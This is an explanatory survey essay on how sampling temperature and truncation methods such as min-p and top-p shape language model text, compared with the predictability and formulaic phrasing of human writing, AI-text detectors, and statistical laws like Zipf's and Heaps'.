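Min-p began as a hobby project to find out whether small open models could write varied and interesting stories. It is promoted as adapting to the context. In one example, *Turning Up the Heat* uses an unfinished sentence saying that rainbows result from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1 the model gives *light* a probability of 98.3%. At T = 3 this drops to 34.4%, and top-p then admits *water*, *a* and *moisture*, while min-p keeps only *light* and *sunlight*. When a story could continue in many ways, min-p keeps many tokens.

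Nguyen and colleagues claimed, partly on the evidence of benchmark scores, that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model Mistral 7B scored 25.9% with min-p and 25.0% with top-p at T = 1. At T = 2 it scored 26.3% with min-p and 6.5% with top-p. GPQA offers four answers per question, so guessing would score 25%, and min-p's advantage at T = 2 was that the model could still name an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, min-p did preserve some real ability at T = 1.5, where the model scored 18.4% with it and 0.7% with top-p, but at T = 0.7 the model scored above 35% with either method.

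The claim about diversity rested more on human ratings. Another model, Llama 3 70B, wrote stories under various settings, and 54 people rated sets of three stories for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 10. The original paper reported that min-p consistently beat top-p.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reexamined the published data and found that the raters had also scored plain sampling, with no truncation. The min-p paper had left out these scores, a third of the total, without saying so. Schaeffer and colleagues then ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both measures at three temperatures, using the looser truncation settings that min-p's developers had told them to use. Min-p was significantly better in five. After a correction for running so many tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling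 at T = 3 remained significant. The correction is strict, and five out of twelve is more than chance would give, but the results did not support the min-p paper's claim that min-p was "consistently" better.

The original paper pooled all the settings to reach its conclusion. One of them was top-p at 0.1, which leaves only the most likely token at most steps. Raters found three stories generated this way much alike and gave them 2.4 for diversity at T = 1.

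In the looser condition at T = 1, min-p scored 8.02 for quality and 7.74 for diversity, against 7.96 and 7.66 for plain sampling. These gaps are much smaller than the noise. Plain sampling has no truncation setting, so its scores in the stricter and looser conditions should differ only by chance. Its quality scores were 7.55 and 7.96, a gap of 0.41, which is larger than min-p's lead of 0.35 over top-p. Plain sampling also scored 7.85 for quality at T = 2, almost as high as at T = 1, although Roush and colleagues describe its output at T = 2 as word salad from the first paragraph. Either some truncation was still running when the stories were generated or the raters were not reading very closely, and in both cases the study is weak evidence for any view of diversity.

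Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and ran a second study, with whole stories and less extreme top-p settings, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p did better in that study only under conditions where every method scored worse than it did under other conditions, so a person who wanted good and varied stories would choose a lower temperature. They also used about 6,000 hours of processor time to compare methods on GSM8K. When each method had the same amount of tuning, min-p did about as well as the others.

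Later work has narrowed the disagreement. Three of min-p's authors also co-wrote the 2026 paper on long texts, which reports that most methods perform about the same at T = 1. In one of its tests, an AI agent tried to fix 50 real software bugs. At T = 1 it fixed 46% of them with either top-p or min-p. At T = 1.5 it fixed none with top-p and 48% with min-p. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on thirteen models. Truncation helped where a high temperature had damaged accuracy, but twelve of the thirteen models kept their accuracy at the temperatures people use in practice. Min-p is therefore useful at high temperatures, which few people have a reason to choose.

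Part of the damage comes from applying the temperature before truncating, as three widely used programs for running open models do. In the four-token example at T = 2, the first three probabilities then add up to only 0.84, so top-p at 0.9 includes the fourth token again. With a real vocabulary, Roush and colleagues found that the number of tokens top-p allowed at one point in a science-fiction story rose from 4 at T = 1 to 51,845 at T = 2. When they truncated first, text sampled with min-p kept its quality even at T = 3.

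The method that came out best in that paper is top-nσ, which keeps the tokens whose raw scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature scales the scores and the standard deviation by the same factor, so it doesn't change which tokens are kept. In the strictest common setting, top-nσ kept a median of one token per step, so at half the steps or more only one token could be chosen, which helps explain why high temperature did not hurt its results. Even at T = 1, the median was one token for min-p and two for top-p. The paper's main results measure correctness and judged quality, so they do not show that a model run at high temperature with good truncation writes more varied text.

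### Temperature as the "creativity parameter"

People who use language models for fiction often call temperature the creativity setting. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that name is accurate. The researchers gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, a post-trained model, the request "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, and kept top-k at 50 to keep the text coherent. At the lowest temperature, the model produced only one story that differed from the baseline story generated by greedy decoding.

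Thirty-six people each read five of 31 stories. They rated how novel and how typical each story was compared with the baseline, and how cohesive and how hard to follow it was on its own, all on five-point scales. For each unit of temperature, novelty rose by 0.31 points (standard error 0.14) and difficulty by 0.24 (0.12). Typicality and cohesion did not change reliably. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 would thus make a story about 0.6 points more novel and about half a point harder to follow. That is roughly what one would expect if, as Stech objects, the extra variation falls at random places in the text.

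Peeperkorn and colleagues also generated 100 stories at each temperature and measured how far each was from the baseline. The wording already differed a good deal at T = 0.33, and raising T above 1 added little. The ranges for meaning overlapped heavily across temperatures. The team concluded that a higher temperature makes it more likely that a few samples will include something new, but does not widen the range of stories.

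The study is small, with one prompt and one model, and its raters agreed with one another less than researchers usually require, especially about novelty. It also judged novelty only against the greedy story, so a story rated as novel could still resemble many others by the same model or by people.

The question came up again in 2026, in an argument about whether models all give the same answers to open-ended requests. An earlier study had tried min-p as a remedy, found that it left most of the sameness in place, and inferred that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this inference in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They argue that the trial showed only that min-p does not increase diversity, and they report that changing the prompt reliably does. Schaeffer also led the critique of min-p, so the paper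 is not a neutral source. But the result makes sense, because a different prompt can change which token ranks first, while temperature cannot.

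## The second reply: human speech is also full of set phrases

The other common reply to the critics is that chatbots do reuse familiar wording, but so do people. Many emails open with "I hope you're well" and close with "let me know if you have any questions." O'Connor points to pop songs, which tend to mirror the rhymes and chord progressions of other pop songs, and to politicians' speeches, which borrow from earlier speeches that were already full of phrases from the Bible. Linguists have studied this kind of reuse for decades, and much of what they have found supports the reply, but it is harder to show that people are as predictable as machines.

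### Idioms, set phrases and lexical bundles

An idiom is a set phrase whose meaning you can't work out from its words, such as "kick the bucket" or "at sixes and sevens" (in confusion). Other set phrases, such as "nice to meet you", "as far as I know" and "strong coffee", can be understood from their words. They count as set because English speakers usually choose them over other wordings with the same meaning. "Powerful coffee" is grammatical and easy to understand, but hardly anyone says it.

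A lexical bundle is a sequence of three or more words that recurs often across many texts. Researchers find bundles by computer, counting word sequences without considering meaning or grammar, so many bundles are fragments. Bao and Liu (2022), in *A Corpus Study of Lexical Bundles Used Differently in Dissertations Abstracts*, give examples such as "on the other hand", "the nature of the" and "in this dissertation I". Older methods of studying phrases would usually miss the last one because it stops in the middle of a clause.

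Linguists call this area formulaic language, and they disagree about what it includes. Trklja and Grabowski (2021), in *Formulaic language*, a volume they edited, write that studies of the subject share only the minimum assumption that people have used the expression repeatedly. A chapter by Joan Bybee and Ricardo Napoleão de Souza shows how hard it is to apply a stricter definition. They sorted 239 adjective-noun pairs from American conversations into set phrases and free combinations. They could clearly judge whether a pair meant more than its two words, but not whether its wording was fixed, because many of the phrases belonged to groups of similar phrases.

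### The idiom principle

In 1991 the British linguist John Sinclair contrasted two accounts of how people put a text together. Under the open-choice principle, a sentence is a row of slots, and a speaker can fill each slot with any word that grammar and sense allow. Under the idiom principle, a speaker has a large stock of partly built phrases, and each phrase is a single choice even though it looks like several. For example, people choose "of course" as a whole. Sinclair held that people normally follow the idiom principle and switch to open choice when they have a reason to.

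Andrew Pawley and Frances Syder had argued in 1983 that fluent speech would be impossible without such a stock. They wanted to explain two puzzles. Someone proposing marriage says "I want to marry you" and not "My becoming your spouse is what I want". English grammar allows both, so speakers must know more than grammar to choose the one that sounds natural. People also often speak several clauses without hesitating, though they seem able to plan only about one clause at a time. Pawley and Syder explained both puzzles by proposing that native speakers have memorized a vast number of clause-length expressions, some complete and others with gaps to fill. Using these saves effort, which speakers can put into planning what comes next.

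Other evidence fits this account. People say set phrases faster than comparable new ones. Some people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can't build a sentence but can still swear or say "how are you?".

### How much English is ready-made

The most cited count is from 2000, by the linguists Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren. As Bao and Liu report it, ready-made sequences made up 58.6% of spoken English and 52.3% of written English.

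Erman and Warren searched short extracts by hand for combinations of at least two words that native speakers prefer to an equivalent alternative. They counted a combination as ready-made if replacing a word with a synonym changed its meaning, function or naturalness. "I'm afraid we've sold out" counts because "I'm frightened we've sold out" is no longer an apology. This test includes far more than idioms, because it also counts grammatical combinations and contractions such as "it's", which speakers use all the time.

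Other definitions of a set phrase give different shares. In 2001, Pauline Foster asked native speakers to mark the ready-made phrases in transcripts of speech, and the phrases that most of them agreed on made up 32% of the text. Counting lexical bundles gives a much lower share. Bao and Liu collected 700 dissertation abstracts by Chinese doctoral students of linguistics and 700 by American ones, and looked for three-word sequences that occurred at least 60 times per million words and in at least 14 of the 700 abstracts. They found 20,154 instances in about 614,000 words by the Chinese students and 5,798 in about 247,000 words by the Americans. At three words each, these make up roughly 10% and 7% of the text. A lower threshold would raise both figures.

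So "more than half of English is ready-made" is true under a generous definition. It is also a claim about convention, since Erman and Warren's test can show that English speakers prefer one wording to another, but not that a particular speaker retrieved the phrase whole from memory. Some ready-made wording is particular to one speaker. In a count from 2000, speakers who gave a short speech on the same topic twice, once for practice, repeated between 48% and 80% of it in identical strings. Only a listener who had heard the practice run could have predicted much of the second version.

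### How guessable English is

Shannon tested directly how easily a reader can guess what comes next, which the share of set phrases in a text does not measure. In the version of the guessing game that produced the famous estimate, a person who missed a letter kept guessing until it was right, and he recorded the number of guesses. One of the passages began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". Of its 102 letters and spaces, the person got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, while 8 took more than five. In "reverse", the *r* took 15 guesses and the *v* 17, but the next four letters took one or two each. In "motorcycle", the *m* took seven and the next four letters took one each.

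Shannon argued that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. An identical twin who made exactly the same guesses could recover the whole passage from the numbers alone, by guessing each letter the number of times listed. The entropy of English can therefore be no higher than the entropy of the guess numbers, which are simpler to analyse because most of them are 1.

The numbers give only a range for the entropy. Suppose a person needs one guess 80% of the time and two guesses 20% of the time. If the odds were 80 to 20 at every letter, the entropy would be 0.72 bits per letter. But the person would have the same record if they were certain of 60% of the letters and torn between two equally likely candidates for the other 40%, guessing right half the time. The entropy would then be only 0.4 bits. Shannon's upper and lower bounds correspond to these two cases.

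For his main estimate, Shannon showed a person 100 characters at a time from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and asked for the next one. The first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. These bounds rest on one person, one book and a hundred guessed characters, and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. In theory, the upper bound can only fall as the reader sees more of the text, but in his results it rose from 2.2 to 2.8 bits between five and six known letters, then fell to 1.8.

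Most later estimates are near the upper end. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter and got about 1.3 bits. A language model from 1996 reached 1.22, according to *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, and a crowdsourced version of the guessing game with hundreds of people gave about the same figure. The estimate depends on who guesses, what kind of text they read and how the researchers calculate it.

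An English word has about 4.5 letters plus a space, so these figures of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character come to about 3.3 to 7.2 bits per word. That is as uncertain as a choice among 10 to 140 equally likely words. Most English words are much easier to guess than a random draw from the dictionary, but a reader who knows the preceding two lines is still far from certain of the next word.

### The parallel with language models

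Lexical priming, a theory that the linguist Michael Hoey set out in 2005, offers the most precise comparison between human speech and machine text. Hoey proposed that each time people meet a word, they also register the words around it, the grammar it appears in and the kind of text it belongs to, which primes them to use it in the same contexts. Someone who has often heard "strong coffee" becomes likely to say it. This is also a fair description of how a base model is trained. On this view, the objection that chatbots merely repeat patterns they have met also applies to how people learn to talk.

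O'Connor argues that people can produce endless new sentences but usually don't, which is a more modest claim than the article's headline that humans are "just as unoriginal". The article contrasts the linguist Noam Chomsky, who stresses this ability, with the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, for whom every word carries traces of its earlier users. O'Connor concludes that both are right. One example is the songwriter Colin Meloy, who asked ChatGPT for a song in his own style and found the result "remarkably mediocre" but also uncannily close. The article contains no measurement of how original people or machines are.

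The best experimental support comes from *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024, later published in *PNAS*), which studies how English turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in *-ish* almost always take *-ness* (selfishness), and those in *-able* usually take *-ity* (availability), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either. The team invented 200 adjectives, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and checked which noun GPT-J, a 2021 model whose training text is public, gave the higher probability. They also gave the relevant words from that text to two simpler programs, one that worked out rules and one that compared each new word with stored examples.

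For *-ish* and *-able*, the two programs matched GPT-J equally well. For *-ive* and *-ous*, the example-based program agreed with GPT-J on 69% and 70% of the words, and the rule-based program on 66% of each. That lead is small, but other evidence also suggests that GPT-J generalises from examples. It was more confident about nouns that were common in its training text than about rare ones, even with the regular endings. If it were applying a rule, a word's frequency should not affect its confidence. The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* presents generalising from examples as surprisingly human-like, although most of the experiments were on GPT-J, not ChatGPT.

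The same paper also found that people seem to form a new word according to how many different words follow a pattern, while GPT-J relies on how often each of those words appears in its training text. For the invented adjective *pepulative*, the number of different words favours the noun *pepulativity*, because 88 real adjectives in *-lative* have a noun in *-ity* and 27 have one in *-ness*. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" 26 times, and GPT-J preferred *pepulativeness*. When 22 native speakers judged the invented words, GPT-J agreed with the majority on 63% of the *-ive* words and 50% of the *-ous* words, where chance would give 50%. The later GPT-4 agreed on 44% and 40%.

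This supports part of the reply, since models do seem to extend remembered examples, as people do. But a learner that counts every occurrence gives more weight to whatever people repeat most, which is roughly what the critics suspect. The experiment covered only two suffixes, so it can't show whether models treat whole phrases the same way.

### From "both predictable" to "equally predictable"

The reply is usually that people talk largely in ready-made phrases, that these phrases are predictable, and that people are therefore about as predictable as chatbots. The evidence for ready-made phrases is good, though their share of speech depends on how they are defined. The problem with the argument is what it means by "predictable".

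A set phrase is easy to guess only once it has begun, so a writer's predictability also depends on how evenly they choose among phrases.

Suppose two writers use only four-word set phrases, and the first word always identifies the phrase. Anna picks among 32 phrases with equal probability. Ben uses one of them 90% of the time and the other 31 equally often the rest of the time. Each of Anna's choices has an entropy of five bits, and each of Ben's has just under one. Erman and Warren would find that both texts are 100% ready-made, but Anna's is about five times as hard to predict. So neither the share of set phrases in human speech nor a finding that machines use them too can show how predictable people are. Counting set phrases in machine and human text would show which contains more, but not how evenly each spreads its choices.

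Different people also choose different phrases. Bao and Liu found 274 frequent bundles among the Chinese students and 195 among the Americans, but only 101 were frequent in both groups. Most of the others appeared in both collections, but at different rates. A bundle could count as frequent even if it was missing from 98% of the abstracts. So even in dissertation abstracts, which have firm conventions, knowing the common phrases does not tell a reader which ones a particular student will use. The fact that each person has habits therefore does not answer the critics' charge of homogeneity.

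One can measure whether human and machine text are equally predictable, word by word. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, had GPT-4o imitate texts from a large collection of published Czech, then used a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B, to calculate the average surprisal per token. It was 3.30 for the human texts and 2.14 for the imitations. Surprisal is logarithmic, so by this measure the human writers had the equivalent of at least twice as many choices at each token. Part of this gap probably comes from the temperature of 0.7 at which GPT-4o wrote. Human text also had higher average surprisal in comparisons using Wikipedia articles and news stories.

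But human texts also differed a good deal from one another. Czech thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT had an average surprisal of 2.34, much closer to that of GPT-4o's imitations than to that of the published texts it imitated. So the defenders are right that some human writing is about as predictable as some machine writing, but in this test, human and machine texts of the same kind were not equally predictable.

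### Human writers whom detectors mistook for machines

The best-known cases of human writing that looks predictable come from AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Many early detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. In 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*). On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as machine-written. All seven mislabelled the same 18 essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the others. On 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the detectors mislabelled an average of about 5%.

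Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with word choices more like a native speaker's, and false flags fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, flags on them rose to 57%. Plain vocabulary was probably a large part of the reason for the false flags, but the samples were small, and the two groups of writers also differed in age and task.

Newer detectors do better, although the results depend heavily on the detector. Al Ali and colleagues ran the same essays through a commercial detector, Plagramme, which wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, a smaller gap than with older detectors. Its classifications had almost no correlation with surprisal, so something other than predictability must explain the remaining errors. In Czech, the researchers found no consistent bias against non-native writers. Intermediate learners' essays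 even had a higher average surprisal than those of native schoolchildren (3.48 against 3.19), probably because spelling and grammar mistakes are hard to predict. A small vocabulary makes text easier to predict, but in Czech, which has many word endings, the mistakes seem to have a larger effect.

Commercial detectors have the best results. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them in 2026 on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. Work by established authors is an easy test for bias against learners. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran a better one in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, using GPTZero on essays from applicants to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT was released,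 and the team found no sign of more false flags for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. However, GPTZero gave the team free access to its software, and applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than the average learner.

Freely available detectors can be much worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on more than 100,000 documents that non-native writers had sent to a professional editing service before ChatGPT was released. The four that relied on simple token statistics, such as average probability, flagged nearly everything, while two others flagged 0.2% or less. The study used the same cut-off for every detector, so a badly placed cut-off may partly explain the highest rates. It also had no comparison group of native writers. But the documents came in pairs, before and after correction by a native-speaking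 editor. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the originals and 32% of the edited versions, while MAGE flagged 17% and 8%. Polishing a human text can therefore make it more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported that the detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper also raises the worry that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' prose for a machine's, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

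These errors give the defenders only a little support. They show that a person can write text with low surprisal, which the critics don't need to deny. If people and chatbots wrote in the same ready-made way, no program could separate them as reliably as the best detectors now do. But the detectors' success doesn't prove that a chatbot's next word is easier to guess. Pangram does not use perplexity at all, and the detectors that Al Ali and colleagues tested depended on it only weakly. A program can recognise a chatbot by its habits of style even where each word is no easier to guess than a person's.

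## Whether sampled text follows the same statistical laws as human text

A guessing game tests a text one word at a time, but human writing also has regularities that show up only over thousands of words, such as how quickly new words become rarer and how far the subject of one page carries over to the next. Since at least 2017, researchers have used these regularities to check whether machine text behaves like human text. The calibration argument implies that it should, provided a good base model writes it at T = 1, and experiments mostly support this. But chatbots seldom run under those conditions, and a text can follow these regularities closely without making sense.

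### Three laws

**Zipf's law** describes how often words occur. If one ranks the words of a long text from the commonest to the rarest, the frequency *f* of the word at rank *r* is roughly

*f*(*r*) = *K* / *r*ᵃ

where *K* is a constant and the exponent *a* is close to 1. If the commonest word occurs 60,000 times in a million words, the second occurs about 30,000 times, the tenth 6,000 times and the thousandth 60 times. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the law is a straight line, and *a* is its steepness.

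**Heaps' law** describes how vocabulary grows. A text of *n* words contains about

*V*(*n*) = *K* × *n*ᵇ

different words, with *b* below 1, because the longer a text gets, the more of its words have already appeared. If *b* is 0.6, a text ten times as long has only about four times as many different words. A long essay of 10,000 words might contain 2,500 different ones, and a novel of 100,000 words about 10,000.

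The third regularity concerns **long-range correlations**. If a page mentions a whale, the pages after it are more likely than usual to mention one too. The strength of such links falls with the distance *d* between two words, roughly as

*C*(*d*) = *K* / *d*ᶜ

This decay is slow. If *c* is 0.2, the correlation at a thousand words is still 63% of what it was at a hundred. If the correlation instead decayed exponentially, halving every ten words, less than a thousandth would remain after a hundred words.

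The first two laws do not depend on word order. Shuffling the words of *Bleak House* would leave its word frequencies unchanged but destroy its long-range correlations.

### A network trained on Dickens

Before current models, programmers often generated text with LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which read text step by step and keep a running memory of it. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) found that text from an LSTM follows both Zipf's law and Heaps' law. In *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018) then looked for the temperature that gives the closest match.

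A network trained on eighteen works by Charles Dickens, about 24 million characters, generated new text one character at a time at temperatures from 0.1 to 3. At low temperatures the Zipf exponent was higher than in Dickens, so frequency fell too steeply from common words to rarer ones. At high temperatures it was lower. The exponents of both Zipf's law and Heaps' law matched those of Dickens at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9. The entropy of the generated text was closest to that of the novels at about 0.9.

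For comparison, the team built Markov models, which choose each character based only on the previous two to twelve. They also came close to Dickens's word frequencies but did badly on correlations. To measure correlations, the team gave each character a number and followed the running total of the deviations from the average. If distant characters are unrelated, the total wanders randomly, straying about ten times as far over a stretch a hundred times as long. With long-range correlations, it strays further. The Markov text behaved almost exactly like shuffled Dickens, while the network's text came closest to real Dickens at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.

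Matching the word frequencies of human text is an easy test, which a program with a memory of a few letters can nearly pass, and matching its correlations is harder. Neither test measures whether the text makes sense. For example, at T = 0.9, where its statistics were about the closest to Dickens's, the network wrote "And so the position and paper escaped you by the Major".

### The search for a special temperature

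Modern models write far better than that, and physicists have become interested in how abruptly their text changes with sampling temperature. A magnet suddenly loses its magnetism when heated past a certain point, a change physicists call a phase transition. Exactly at that point, correlations often decay slowly, following a power law, as they do in human language.

Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, looked for such a point in Pythia, a family of small base models, using no truncation. They replaced every word in the generated texts with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position correlates with a proper noun at another. At T = 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero as the distance grew, because the text looped and each line predicted all the others. At T =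 1.6, it fell quickly because the text was incoherent. At T = 1, it followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.2.

They also added up the correlations over whole texts. The total kept growing with text length below a temperature of about 1 and levelled off above it. The team found the same change in larger Pythia models and in models trained on Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. It appeared only after about a hundred training steps. They conclude that human language lies on the border between repetition and disorder.

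The models predicted a sample of English text best at T = 1, and the team takes this as a sign that language resembles the model at the transition. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models were trained at T = 1 to predict text from that same collection, so they should do best there whether or not a transition exists. The team also acknowledges that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even far below T = 1, and suggests that these models would still break down eventually, but only in texts longer than people ask for.

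Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, reached a similar result by another method. Two small models, one of them instruction-tuned, continued the opening of *Moby-Dick* for 10,000 words or tokens at a range of temperatures. Mikhaylovskiy represented each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and calculated how similar, on average, words a given distance apart were. The texts fell into three states, which the paper compares to a solid, a critical state and a gas:

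- At low temperatures the text is periodic, like a crystal. At T = 0.1 one model kept coming back to a creature "in the act of devouring a whale", then a ship, then a man.
- At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the text is readable and its correlations can follow a power law, as in human writing.
- At high temperatures the text is gibberish, and its correlations decay exponentially.

The periodic state ended at a temperature of about 0.8 in both models. The human-like correlations extended over only about 2,000 words. When Mikhaylovskiy measured them over 6,000 words, no temperature gave a clear power law. The study had only ten texts per temperature, and many of the curves were too messy to classify, so the 2,000-word limit is approximate.

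In *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (2025), Mikhaylovskiy found that these two laws hold for machine text only in a narrow range of temperatures. The temperature that produced the most human-like word statistics was close to 1 for all the base models except the large Llama models, and higher for instruction-tuned models, which most resemble chatbots.

Kühn and Rosenow's October 2026 paper, *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, casts doubt on the idea of a special temperature. They studied an artificial language with sixteen symbols. Each sentence starts as one symbol, which produces two, and each of those produces two more, until after ten generations there are 1,024 symbols in a row. Since the rules are known exactly, one can calculate the true probability of every next symbol and apply a temperature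 to it without training a model. The correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested. Temperature changed the strength and exponent of the correlations only gradually. The correlations did not level off at low temperatures or clearly switch to exponential decay at high ones.

The correlation decays as a power law because of the shape of the tree. Neighbours with the same parent are two steps apart, one up and one down. Symbols at opposite ends of a row of sixteen are eight steps apart, four up and four down. Each doubling of the distance along the row therefore adds only about two steps on the tree. If each step keeps 80% of the correlation, each doubling keeps 64%, which gives a power law with an exponent of about 0.64. A higher temperature would lower the 80% and raise the exponent, but the decay would still be a power law. Real texts also have a nested structure, with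 words inside sentences inside chapters, so their slow decay may come from that structure rather than from a delicate balance between order and disorder.

Kühn and Rosenow note that an artificial grammar can't rule out a transition in real models. At the highest temperatures, the correlations were also so faint that they had as few as three points to fit a curve to. Their result undermines inferring a special temperature from power-law correlations, but it doesn't explain the loops of the Pythia models. The loops may come from how models learn rather than from language, since Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 made a phrase more probable each time it was repeated.

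Which account is right matters little for the argument about chatbots. Under either one, text sampled at T = 1 from a model that has learned a language well has correlations like those of the language, as the calibration argument implies. It is still unclear how gradually the statistics drift at the lower temperatures people commonly use.

### What a match leaves out

Other things besides language follow Zipf's and Heaps' laws. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) notes similar behaviour in the codes that neural networks use to compress images. So a match on these two laws rules out some kinds of bad text, such as endless loops and random strings, but does not show that the writing is good.

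The laws also ignore which words a text uses. Swapping *sea* and *tapestry* throughout a text would not change the result of either Zipf's law or Heaps' law. A chatbot could overuse a word and the curve would still look normal, as long as some other word became rarer to make room. Zipf's law doesn't reveal how similar texts are to one another, either. If a chatbot answered a thousand requests with the same essay, the collection would have the same Zipf curve as the single essay. Heaps' law would fail, because no new words would appear after the first copy, but it might well hold if the essays shared a plot and differed in wording.

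Machine text that follows Zipf's law may still have a different slope from human text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, compared human and machine versions of nine collections of text. For eight, ranging from forum posts to scientific papers, they had the chat model Llama 3 8B rewrite human documents without changing the meaning. The ninth contained human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. They fitted one slope to the 2,000 most common words and another to the rest.

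Among common words, the machine's slope was flatter than the human slope in eight of the nine collections, meaning that its word choices were spread more evenly. Among rarer words, it was steeper in all nine. In a collection of forum answers, the exponent for rarer words was 1.65 for people and 1.85 for Llama 3, so from the 2,000th to the 20,000th most common word, frequency would fall about 44-fold in the human text and 71-fold in the machine text. The pattern held at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1 in the three collections on which the team varied the temperature.

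These results are about a chat model, so they don't contradict the finding that base models match human statistics at T = 1. They do suggest that raising the temperature to 1 is not enough to give a chatbot a human distribution of rare words. Rewriting may exaggerate the effect, because a program restating someone else's document is unlikely to add rare words of its own. But the slope was also steeper in ChatGPT's answers, which were not rewrites (1.79 against 1.70). *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also reports steeper slopes for machine text. Its human and machine curves looked very similar for single words but differed more for sequences of words.

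### The words that truncation removes

The experiments on phase transitions used no truncation, but many people who run models use it. Top-k and top-p discard the least probable tokens before each draw, yet human writers sometimes choose those tokens. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garces Arias, Sapargali and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave five open models 5,261 human-written passages from fiction, Wikipedia and news, and checked whether the usual cut-offs would have excluded each token the writer chose.

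Keeping only the ten most probable tokens would have excluded 18% of the writers' choices. Keeping the fifty most probable would have excluded 8%, as would top-p at 0.9. The excluded tokens were mostly content words, such as names and technical terms, while words like *the* and *of* were almost never excluded. The writers chose the model's top-ranked token about half the time, so greedy decoding would have missed the other half of their choices.

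Garces Arias and colleagues call the excluded region a blind spot. They explain it by saying that people pick the word that suits what they want to say, even if it is rare, whereas truncated sampling can pick only probable words. This may be true, but the exclusion rates aren't evidence for it, because top-p excludes a share of tokens by design. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, top-p at 0.9 would exclude up to 10% of the tokens in human text. The share would usually be a little under 10%, because top-p keeps the token that takes the total probability past 0.9.

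| Top-p setting | Most that a perfect model would exclude | Human tokens excluded, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 28.7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 15.6% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 8.0% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 3.9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.8% |

Every measured figure is slightly below the maximum, roughly as expected if the models' probabilities were about right. The figures are therefore not evidence that human word choice differs from sampling from the model's distribution. They do show that truncation removes some of the names and precise terms that make a passage specific. Sampling with top-p at 0.9 excludes roughly the least expected tenth of a writer's word choices, in exchange for fewer errors.

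The second half of the study compared human passages with more than 1.8 million machine texts from eight models under 53 decoding settings. It used a separate model, OPT-2.7B, to compute surprisal, which is higher when the next token is harder to predict. Human text had an average surprisal of 2.73 per token, against 2.28 for top-p at 0.95, 2.13 for top-k with *k* = 50 and about 1.67 for beam search. By this measure, all three kinds of machine text were more predictable on average than human text of the same genres.

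The team also trained simple classifiers on two numbers for each text, its average surprisal and a measure of how rarely it repeats short word sequences. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of human and machine text and 0.5 means guessing, the classifiers scored 0.997 for beam search and 0.956 for top-p. They scored only 0.53 for news that Falcon 2 wrote at T = 1 with no cut-off, so that text hardly differed from human news on these two statistics. The calibration argument predicts this result, though few combinations of model and subject came so close. Text with human-like statistics was not necessarily good. In an earlier study that the team draws on, raters gave human passages 3.26 out of 5, top-p 2.69 and temperature sampling 2.42.

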